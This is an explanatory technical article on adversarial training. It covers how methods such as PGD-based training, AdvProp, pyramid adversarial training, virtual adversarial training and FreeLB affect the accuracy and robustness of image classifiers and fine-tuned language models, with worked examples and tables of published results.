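# When adversarial training improves accuracy: AdvProp, FreeLB and the robustness–accuracy trade-off

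## What is the claimed trade-off between robustness and accuracy?

Engineers use adversarial training to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. They train it on inputs that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes. This usually works, but it also usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered inputs. A few methods, including AdvProp for photographs and several for text, use the same kind of altered inputs but make models more accurate.

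### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to raise a model's error. The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change allowed. For images, it usually limits how far each pixel value may move on a scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every pixel value by up to 8, which a person will hardly notice.

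Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker makes the worst change allowed within ε. Researchers can't test every allowed change to a photograph, so they run a strong attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

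Much of this work relies on an attack named projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it at a random point within ε of the original image. They compute how the loss L (the number that training is meant to lower) changes with each pixel, and move every pixel a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. They then pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and repeat:

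xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and Π for the pulling back.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its objective is a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over r of L(θ, x + r, y) ], with no entry of the perturbation r larger than ε

where E is the average over examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice each training step runs PGD against the current model, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images as if they were the data. A classical result in optimisation, Danskin's theorem, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite meet its conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell steadily all the same.

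Ordinary training uses only unaltered examples, apart from the usual data augmentation such as random crops and flips. Mixed training uses both these clean examples and adversarial ones, and adds the two losses.

### The usual cost

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports the typical result on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, of which 10,000 are used for testing. Switching from ordinary to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. This means that the model classified about 4,230 more test photographs correctly under attack, but about 790 fewer correctly when there was no attack.

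Mądry and colleagues report the same 95.2%, 87.3% and 45.8%. They used ε = 8/255, with seven PGD steps per image during training and twenty in the test. When they tested the same network with only seven steps, robust accuracy was 50.0%, which shows how much the figure depends on the attack. Both networks in the comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues classified every training image correctly, and the adversarially trained one did so even under attack. It lost accuracy only on new images, so it was large enough to fit the perturbed training images.

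Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy more as the perturbation size ε increases. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a narrower network on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation sizes. With ordinary training, it reached 92.2% standard accuracy, but its robust accuracy was only 1.0% at ε = 2/255 and zero at 8/255.

| ε | Standard accuracy, mixed training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, mixed training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
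|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 88.3% | 86.5% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.7% | 79.6% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

Adding clean images to each batch recovers some standard accuracy but reduces robust accuracy. It does not bring the network back to 92.2% at any of these sizes.

### A distribution on which the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the accuracy lost in adversarial training may be due to the data, and that a better training method might not recover it. Their example was an artificial classification problem simple enough to solve by hand.

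Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. In this example, d = 900, η = 0.1 and p = 0.95. A single weak feature is nearly useless because its sign matches the label only about 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√900, or about 0.033. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

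Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to ε = 0.2. This is small compared with the natural spread of any one weak feature, but the attacker can push all 900 in the same direction. Their average then shifts from 0.1 on the correct side of zero to 0.1 on the wrong side, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on it falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

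One might hope for some cleverer rule that gets the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that there is none. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

δp / (1 − p)

The bound holds because an attacked example can look exactly like a natural example of the other class. Suppose the true label is +1 and the strong feature agrees with it, but the attacker has shifted the weak features to point to −1. Natural examples with label −1 look the same when their strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that is right on the attacked example must be wrong on the matching natural ones. Natural examples whose strong feature is wrong make up a share 1 − p of the data, so a classifier with total error δ can be wrong on at most a fraction δ/(1 − p) of them. It can therefore be right on at most that fraction of the attacked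 examples whose strong feature agrees with the label. These are a share p of all examples, so they contribute at most pδ/(1 − p) to accuracy under attack. The remaining attacked examples, whose strong feature was already wrong, cannot raise the total above this bound, because getting them right also requires errors on matching natural examples. Those errors count toward the same δ and add less accuracy under attack.

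With p = 0.95, the bound on robust accuracy is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature attains it. The trade-off therefore applies only above 95% standard accuracy, which a classifier can exceed only by letting the weak features override the strong one. More data would not remove the trade-off, because it comes from the distribution itself.

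This result doesn't show how closely photographs resemble the artificial problem. As a partial check, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. This matches what one would expect from the artificial problem, but the task was very easy and the model was of the simplest kind.

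### Early results in the other direction

The idea that adversarial examples might improve standard accuracy dates back to the start of practical adversarial training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained on MNIST with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses. Their attack took a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, which requires much less computation than PGD. The error rate on clean test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly and had an error rate of 1.14% when trained without adversarial examples, but averaged 0.782% over five runs when trained with them. Error on one-step adversarial examples also fell, from 89.4% to 17.9%.

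These are small numbers. The first improvement amounts to ten of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, which chance could easily produce. The drop from 1.14% to 0.782% is larger and held in all five runs, but Goodfellow and colleagues had also changed the rule for when to stop training, so the adversarial examples may not account for all of that drop. As a control, they trained networks on random noise of the same size and reported their error rates under attack (86% to 90%), which leaves open whether noise alone would have improved accuracy on clean digits.

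Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training examples. The gain was clearer on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 or a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As the training set grew, the gain shrank and then became a loss. They interpreted this as a form of data augmentation. When examples are scarce, training the model to give the same answer despite tiny changes to the input supplies information that the data lack, but once examples are plentiful, this mostly keeps the model from using weak but informative features.

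Raghunathan and colleagues confirm only part of this. They too found that adversarial training helped on MNIST, especially with small training sets. But with the full set they found no drop in standard accuracy. They attribute the drop in the earlier experiment to training that had not converged, and a different random initialisation removed it. On CIFAR-10 they found the opposite trend. Over most of the range they tested, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less as the training set grew, and the adversarially trained network was sometimes slightly more accurate only with around a hundred images. The gain on small samples of MNIST therefore looks solid, but the effect of adding data is in doubt. Both groups found that adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 training set reduced standard accuracy.

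### Three claims

People who speak of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy may mean any of the following:

1. Training on adversarial examples always lowers standard accuracy.
2. On some data distributions, no classifier can be both accurate and robust.
3. On real benchmarks, at the usual perturbation sizes, a single classifier must give up accuracy to be robust.

A single sound counterexample would refute the claim about "always", and the MNIST results come close to being one. Even with the full training set, Tsipras and colleagues measured slightly higher standard accuracy on MNIST when ε was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1: 99.36% with adversarial training and 99.43% with mixed training, against 99.31% with ordinary training. These differences amount to only five and twelve test digits. A convincing counterexample needs a harder dataset, a margin well beyond the variation between runs,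 and a baseline with the same network, data and amount of training. The claim would be false even if adversarial examples raised accuracy without making the model any harder to fool.

Some data distributions provably rule out having both robustness and accuracy, so experiments on photographs or text can only show that real data are of a different kind. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies a different kind of distribution mathematically, with two classes and no limit on the classifier's complexity. It proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the boundary of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the latter boundary is smooth. This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the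 strong feature in their distribution takes only two values, which violates the smoothness conditions. Morris and colleagues describe that theorem as one about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier, so using a more flexible model would not remove the trade-off. The bound that Morris and colleagues prove contains a constant that depends on the data, so at a fixed ε such as 8/255 it might permit a large loss of accuracy or hardly any.

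The claim about real benchmarks matters most in practice and requires the most from a counterexample. A single classifier, run the same way on all inputs, would have to withstand strong attacks at around 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet and still match the standard accuracy of an ordinarily trained counterpart. The evidence so far favours the claim. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared nearly all of 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models' standard accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. Across all the leaderboard's tracks, a few robust models beat their match, by 0.4 points at most. Margins that small mean little, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections and had to use a related architecture for about half the models.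 Poor matching is much less likely to explain an average gap of 7.6 points.

High standard accuracy in a robust model does not by itself disprove the trade-off. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 95.76% standard and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That standard accuracy is higher than the 95.2% of the ordinarily trained network in Raghunathan and colleagues' comparison. But Wu and colleagues used a newer architecture, 10,000 epochs of training and four synthetic images for every real one. An ordinarily trained model with the same advantages might well score higher still, so testing the claim requires comparing the robust model with that one.

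## How does AdvProp raise accuracy on images?

AdvProp ("adversarial propagation") is a form of mixed training in which clean and adversarial images pass through the same network, but each kind has its own batch normalization layers. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used it to raise standard accuracy on the full ImageNet benchmark, where earlier supervised training on adversarial images had lowered accuracy. The benchmark has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation photographs.

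### A second set of normalization layers

Batch normalization keeps the features inside a network on a steady scale. For each feature x, the layer computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the current batch. The network learns the scale γ and the offset β. During training the layer also keeps running averages of μ and σ, and it uses those averages at test time, so that the prediction for one photograph doesn't depend on which others are in the batch.

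Training on a mix of clean and adversarial images can skew this calculation. If a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, μ is 1 in a batch with equal numbers of each. Neither kind is then centred, and the running average is wrong for the clean images used at test time. Xie and colleagues proposed that this mismatch was a key reason adversarial images had hurt standard accuracy.

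The AdvProp paper first tested training on adversarial and clean images in separate phases. Its main test networks were EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from B0 (small) to B7 (large). Training B3 only on adversarial images gave 78.2% standard accuracy, against 81.7% with ordinary training. With adversarial images for the first 175 epochs (passes through the training set) and clean images for the rest, B3 recovered to 81.5%, and B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above ordinary training.

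AdvProp uses both kinds throughout. Every batch normalization layer has a main copy and an auxiliary copy, and one training step goes as follows:

1. Attack the current network with PGD, running it with the auxiliary copies, to make an adversarial version of each clean image in the batch.
2. Pass the clean images through the network with the main copies and compute their loss.
3. Pass the adversarial images through with the auxiliary copies and compute theirs.
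4. Add the two losses and update the parameters. The shared weights learn from both kinds of image, and each copy of the normalization layers learns only from its own kind.

If θ stands for the shared weights and φ for the normalization parameters, each step lowers

L(θ, φ_clean, x, y) + L(θ, φ_adv, x + r, y)

where r is the perturbation that PGD found. After training, Xie and colleagues discard the auxiliary copies and run the network in clean mode, with the main copies only. (Running it with the auxiliary copies is adversarial mode.) The extra layers add 0.5% to the parameters of B7 during training and nothing at test time. The default attack has ε = 4/255 and takes five steps of 1/255, each toward a randomly chosen wrong class, so it is somewhat milder than a true worst case.

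### What Xie and colleagues measured

AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%, which means the network classified about 350 more of the 50,000 validation photographs correctly. On the larger B8 network, it raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.5%, the best ImageNet result in 2019 without extra training data. The baselines used the same architecture and automatic data augmentation, but much less computation.

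Xie and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between repeated runs. An accuracy near 85% on 50,000 images has a standard error of about 0.16 points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.7 points but could explain a difference of 0.1 or 0.2. They also chose the best perturbation size for each network using the same validation images on which they report accuracy. This hardly matters for B7, which reached at least 85.0% at every size they tried.

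The table shows how standard accuracy depends on network size and attack strength. Its last column is for clean images in adversarial mode.

| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, ε = 1/255 | AdvProp, ε = 4/255 | AdvProp, ε = 4/255, adversarial mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 73.7% |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 78.6% |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 83.3% |

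The smallest network gained a little from the weak attack and lost a little from the strong one. B7 did slightly better with the strong attack, reaching 85.3% accuracy at ε = 6/255. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples. The exact form of the attack mattered much less. Leaving out the random starting point, or the step that pulls pixels back within ε, changed B7's accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

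The gains were larger on three harder test sets. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, at five severities. Its score is an error rate relative to an older network's, so lower is better. AdvProp lowered B7's score from 59.4 to 52.9. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered but difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. On Stylized-ImageNet, where the images keep their shapes but lose their natural textures, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 26.6%. None of these sets involves an attacker, so they do not measure robust accuracy.

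### How much the second set of layers adds

Xie and colleagues also ran plain mixed training, with a single set of normalization layers. On ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, the second set made the difference between a loss and a gain:

| Network | Ordinary training | Change with mixed training | Change with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
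| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

The effect of mixed training on EfficientNets depended on network size. It left B0 about 1.1 points below ordinary training but brought B7 to 85.1%, and adding the second set of batch-norm layers raised B7 by only another 0.1 points. Almost the whole gain on B7 therefore came from the adversarial images themselves. Xie and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had used perturbations of 16/255 and weaker networks, both of which would make the mismatch between clean and adversarial images worse. The B7 result is also strong evidence against the claim that training on adversarial examples always lowers standard accuracy, since mixed training required no change to the network.

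The separate layers still helped B7 on the harder test sets. Without them, B7 with mixed training scored 56.0 on ImageNet-C and 40.4% on ImageNet-A, roughly halfway between its scores with ordinary training and with AdvProp.

### Is it really the statistics?

To support the mismatch explanation, Xie and colleagues compared the two modes on clean images. Adversarial mode was 3.4 points less accurate on B0 and 1.9 points less accurate on B7, and they took this gap as a measure of how much clean and adversarial images differ. But the modes differ in their learned scale and offset (γ and β) as well as in their statistics (μ and σ), and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

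In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained a ResNet-50 in which clean and adversarial images shared μ and σ but had their own γ and β. It performed about as well as AdvProp in both standard accuracy in clean mode and robust accuracy in adversarial mode, which was above 34%. When the two kinds of image also shared γ and β, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero by the end of training. Rebuffi and colleagues then tried two kinds of normalization that compute their statistics within a single image, so that a mixed batch cannot distort them. Networks with these layers also lost their robustness when clean and adversarial images shared all parameters, and kept it when γ and β were separate.

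This is strong evidence that separate statistics are unnecessary. However, the results differ mainly in robust accuracy, and AdvProp is meant to improve standard accuracy. Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) provide more direct evidence on standard accuracy in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, although they mainly studied ordinary augmentation. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with RandAugment, which applies random distortions such as shears and colour changes, and averaged ten runs. RandAugment alone gave 95.8%. Adding a second, more mildly altered copy of each batch gave 96.1% with a single set of normalization layers. Separating only the mean and variance left accuracy at 96.1%, and separating the scale and offset too raised it to 96.3%. This last gain is small, but it agrees with the ResNet-50 experiment.

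Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the mismatch explanation. When they passed unaugmented images through the main layers and distorted ones through the auxiliary layers, accuracy fell 1.6 points below RandAugment alone. Those main layers had the statistics closest to the test images, so accuracy should have been high if matching statistics were what mattered. Merchant and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the unaugmented images lack variety. They also tried adversarial noise in place of RandAugment. With separate layers, it reached 95.2% accuracy, so on this task random distortions worked better than an attack and took less computation.

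### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no batch normalization. It cuts the image into patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and passes information between the tokens through many layers. It also has a learned vector called the classification token, which starts out the same for every image. Rebuffi and colleagues gave a transformer with 86 million parameters a second classification token, which added 768 parameters. They used one token for clean images and the other for adversarial images, and shared everything else.

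| Training | Standard accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64% |
| Adversarial only | 76.88% |
| Mixed, everything shared | 82.37% |
| Mixed, two classification tokens | 83.56% |
| Mixed, two sets of normalization scales and offsets | 83.63% |

Using the two tokens raised accuracy by 0.92 points over ordinary training. In this version of the network, the final classifier doesn't take the classification token as input, so the token can affect the result only by influencing the other tokens. Putting 60% of the weight on the adversarial loss raised accuracy further, to 83.76%. These figures are for clean mode, in which the network has practically no robust accuracy. The network seems to need some way to treat clean and adversarial images differently, though a very small mechanism seems to be enough.

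Even that may be unnecessary with the right training details. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, shared all parameters in a transformer of the same type and still improved accuracy. Their training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and a similar technique that skips whole layers. Both are usually turned off for adversarial images. When they were, training with an attack on individual pixels lowered standard accuracy from 79.92% to 79.35%. When clean and adversarial images had the same parts switched off, accuracy rose instead to 80.42%.

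Herrmann and colleagues then changed the attack to a pyramid perturbation, which is the sum of three layers: one value for each block of 32 × 32 pixels, one for each block of 16 × 16, and one for each pixel. The attack limits every value to 6/255, then multiplies the 32 × 32 layer by 20 and the 16 × 16 layer by 10. It can therefore strongly brighten or darken large areas, which leaves objects recognisable, but can change fine detail only slightly. Training with this attack raised accuracy to 81.71%, a gain of 1.79 points.

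They also ran a control missing from the AdvProp experiments, in which random noise replaced the attacks. Accuracy was 79.72% with random pixel noise and 80.06% with random pyramid noise, both within 0.2 points of the baseline. So the gains depend on aiming the perturbation at the model's weaknesses, not just on disturbing the images.

The size of the gain depends on the rest of the training. Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, repeated the pyramid method on a smaller transformer. With only crops and flips as augmentation, it raised accuracy from 72.90% to as much as 74.80%. With strong augmentation, the baseline was 79.85% and the best version of the attack added about 0.3 points. The benefits of adversarial images and ordinary augmentation evidently overlap, but not completely, since AdvProp added 0.7 points to a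 B7 that already had strong augmentation.

### What the gain costs

An attack with K steps needs K extra forward and backward passes for every image, and AdvProp then trains on both versions. The total is K + 2 times the cost of ordinary training, or seven times with the default five steps. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, compared versions of the method on a ResNet-50 with this cost in view:

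| Training | Epochs | Relative compute | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 105 | 1 | 76.2% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 105 | 7 | 77.0% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 15 | 1 | 66.8% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 105 | 3 | 77.5% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 35 | 1 | 73.9% |
| Fast AdvProp | 87 | 1 | 76.5% |

At equal compute, AdvProp is far worse than ordinary training, because the network makes only 15 passes through the data. Training with the one-step attack took less compute and gave higher accuracy than training with the five-step attack. But in the transformer experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, one-step attacks left standard accuracy more than a point below that of ordinary training. Rebuffi and colleagues used ε = 4/255, where Mei and colleagues used 1/255, and they suspect that the network had learned to defeat the one-step attack, so the attack no longer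 helped.

Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of the images, with a single step, and reuses the computation behind the attack to update the weights. Mei and colleagues also cut the number of epochs so that total computation matches ordinary training. They halved the weight of the attacked images and rescaled the updates to different parts of the network, and without these two corrections the gain vanished. With them, standard accuracy rose by 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 but did not rise on ResNet-101. Differences this small could be chance. The improvement on ImageNet-C was more consistent, at 2.1 to 3.0 points on all three networks.

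A fair test would compare AdvProp with ordinary training twice, once with AdvProp cut to the ordinary amount of compute and once with ordinary training given seven times as much. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues report the second comparison. Herrmann and colleagues state that longer ordinary training does not improve their transformer, but they give no figures. For convolutional networks, some indirect evidence exists. Merchant and colleagues found that doubling each batch with a second RandAugment copy left accuracy unchanged on CIFAR-10. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 180 epochs with standard augmentation and got 76.3%, hardly more than Mei and colleagues got in 105. Extra compute alone therefore probably doesn't explain AdvProp's gain. But the same 180 epochs with RandAugment gave 77.6%, about what one-step AdvProp reached with more computation. This comparison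 is rough because the two groups' training set-ups differed, but it suggests that on a ResNet-50 good random augmentation is at least as good a use of compute as AdvProp.

At test time, an AdvProp network needs no more computation than an ordinary one. B6 with AdvProp reached 84.8% accuracy, beating an ordinary B7 that needs about twice the computation per image. The extra computation in training could therefore be worthwhile for a model that will classify a great many photographs.

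### Since 2019

ImageNet accuracy has risen since B8 reached 85.5%. The top model on Codesota's leaderboard, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), scores 91.0%. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured 90.13% for EVA-02, a leading transformer, on 625 of the 1,000 classes. They also had people relabel those images, and for about 14% of the images the new labels did not include the original one. Among the top models, a further half-point gain may therefore have as much to do with the labels as with recognising objects.

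Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AdvProp and pyramid training required too much computation to become standard practice. Their version learns one perturbation for the whole dataset, which cut training time from 88.9 hours to 26.6. It gained 0.44 points over ordinary training with strong augmentation, which took only 12.7 hours. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) adapts the underlying idea to microscope images of cells, whose appearance varies from one laboratory run to the next. Its method searches for the worst shift in the mean and spread of the network's internal features, and trains the network to withstand it. AdvProp does not attack these statistics but keeps them separate for clean and adversarial images.

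## How do perturbed word embeddings improve language models?

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Most adversarial methods for text therefore alter the embeddings instead, which are the vectors of numbers a language model uses to represent words or pieces of words. This has usually raised standard accuracy on ordinary language tasks. It is less clear how much of the gain depends on choosing the perturbations adversarially, because random noise sometimes works equally well.

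### Perturbing vectors instead of words

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s. The perturbation size ε limits the length of the whole perturbation, not the change in each number. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, the perturbation is

r = ε · g / ‖g‖

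Dividing g by its length ‖g‖ keeps only the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Suppose g = (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε = 0.5. Then r = 0.5 × (3/5, 4/5) = (0.3, 0.4). To a first approximation, this raises the loss by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5, the largest increase possible with a perturbation of length 0.5.

A model could resist this attack without learning anything useful, just by making its embeddings longer. If every embedding became a hundred times longer, a perturbation of length 0.5 would hardly matter. Miyato and colleagues therefore normalize the embeddings first, subtracting the mean over the vocabulary and dividing by the standard deviation, with each word weighted by its frequency. They then add the loss at s + r to the loss on the clean text, so the method is a form of mixed training.

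The perturbed vectors don't correspond to real words, so an attacker who can only type text could not produce them. Miyato and colleagues therefore offer the method as a way to improve accuracy, not as a defence.

### A loss that needs no labels

Virtual adversarial training compares the model's predictions before and after the perturbation. Its loss is

KL( p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) ), with r chosen to make this as large as possible within ε

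where p(· | s) is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. If a film review has a 90% predicted chance of being positive before the perturbation and 60% after it, the loss is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The correct label appears nowhere in this formula, so the model can also train on unlabelled text.

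To find r, Miyato and colleagues take the gradient at a tiny random displacement and rescale it to length ε. They don't use the gradient at r = 0 because the two predictions are identical there, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction.

The main test was classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The dataset had 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabelled reviews and 25,000 reviews for testing. The model was a recurrent network first trained to predict the next word. All versions, including the baseline, used dropout on the embeddings.

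| Added loss | Reviews it used | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 7.39% |
| Random noise | Labelled | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | Labelled | 6.21% |
| Random noise | Labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | Labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |

Virtual adversarial training cut the number of misclassified reviews from about 1,850 to 1,480, a gain of 1.48 percentage points. In two comparisons with the same reviews, adversarial perturbations beat random ones by 0.99 and 0.87 points, or more than 200 reviews each time. Random noise also helped. When the model also had to keep its predictions steady on unlabelled reviews, noise alone gave 0.61 of the 1.48 points.

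Random noise is weaker than an adversarial perturbation because the input has so many dimensions. An average IMDB review has 239 words and each embedding has 256 numbers, so s, the review's full sequence of embeddings, has about 61,000 dimensions. In a space that large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A random perturbation therefore typically changes the loss by only about 1/250 as much as an adversarial one of the same length, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

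The embeddings also changed. A model trained to predict words learns similar vectors for words that fit the same sentences, even opposites. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". It was sixth after training with noise on labelled reviews, 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training. If a small perturbation can turn "good" into "bad", the model can't classify the perturbed review reliably, so training pushes the two words apart.

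The method also helped on DBpedia, where the task is to sort Wikipedia pages into 14 categories. The error fell from 0.90% to 0.85% with noise and to 0.76% with virtual adversarial training. DBpedia has 560,000 labelled training examples, so the gain doesn't depend on labels being scarce.

Virtual adversarial training alone hurt accuracy in one case, raising the error on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short snippets from film reviews, from 17.9% to 19.1%. The adversarial loss lowered it to 16.8%, and both losses together gave 16.6%. The training data had only 9,596 labelled snippets but 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on unlabelled text overwhelmed the loss on labelled text, so that the model learned to give consistent answers at the expense of correct ones. They averaged the results over five random splits, but each test set had only 1,066 snippets,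 so the 1.2-point increase is about 13 more errors per split.

### FreeLB step by step

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, brought embedding perturbations to BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers that learn from large bodies of text by guessing hidden words. Engineers then fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on one particular task. FreeLB ("free large-batch") changes only the fine-tuning. For each batch, it works as follows:

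1. Start with a small random perturbation δ₀ of the embeddings X.
2. Run the model on the perturbed embeddings and compute the loss. A single backward pass then gives the gradient for the model's parameters and the gradient for the perturbation.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total, without changing the parameters yet.
4. Move the perturbation a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and pull it back if it is now longer than ε.
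5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run K times, then update the parameters once with the total.

The update is therefore

θ ← θ − τ · (1/K) · [ ∇L(θ, X + δ₀, y) + … + ∇L(θ, X + δ_{K−1}, y) ]

where τ is the learning rate and the gradients are with respect to θ. Standard adversarial training with PGD uses only the parameter gradient at the final perturbation and throws the earlier ones away. FreeLB uses one from every step, as if the batch were K times larger. The procedure costs about K times as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

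The first term in the sum comes from a random perturbation, before any attack step. On the four largest tasks, Zhu and colleagues used K = 2, so half of each update came from random noise and half from a one-step attack. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they don't add a separate loss on clean text.

Dropout switches off random parts of the network, so FreeLB keeps the same dropout mask for all K steps to avoid attacking a slightly different network at each step. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, ordinary fine-tuning scored 67.6, FreeLB with changing masks 69.3 and FreeLB with a fixed mask 71.1. Herrmann and colleagues later found the same kind of benefit for images.

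### Where FreeLB helps

The main benchmark was GLUE, a collection of nine English language tasks. On its hidden test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The RoBERTa entry with FreeLB was an ensemble of seven models for each task, so the single-model BERT result is easier to interpret. BERT-base improved on most tasks. Its score rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.5% on MRPC, which involves deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

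Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five random seeds and scored it on GLUE's development sets. The table gives the median score, with the spread between runs in brackets. CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.6 (1.7) | 88.1 (1.2) |
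| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.7 (0.5) | 91.4 (0.7) |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.2 (0.2) | 92.7 (0.1) |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.6 (1.3) | 71.1 (0.9) |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.6 (0.3) | 96.8 (0.2) |

On the three largest tasks, FreeLB scored 0.3 to 0.4 points above RoBERTa's published results. The biggest gains came on small tasks, which fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helps most when there are few training examples. But two other small tasks, MRPC and STS-B, gained less than a point.

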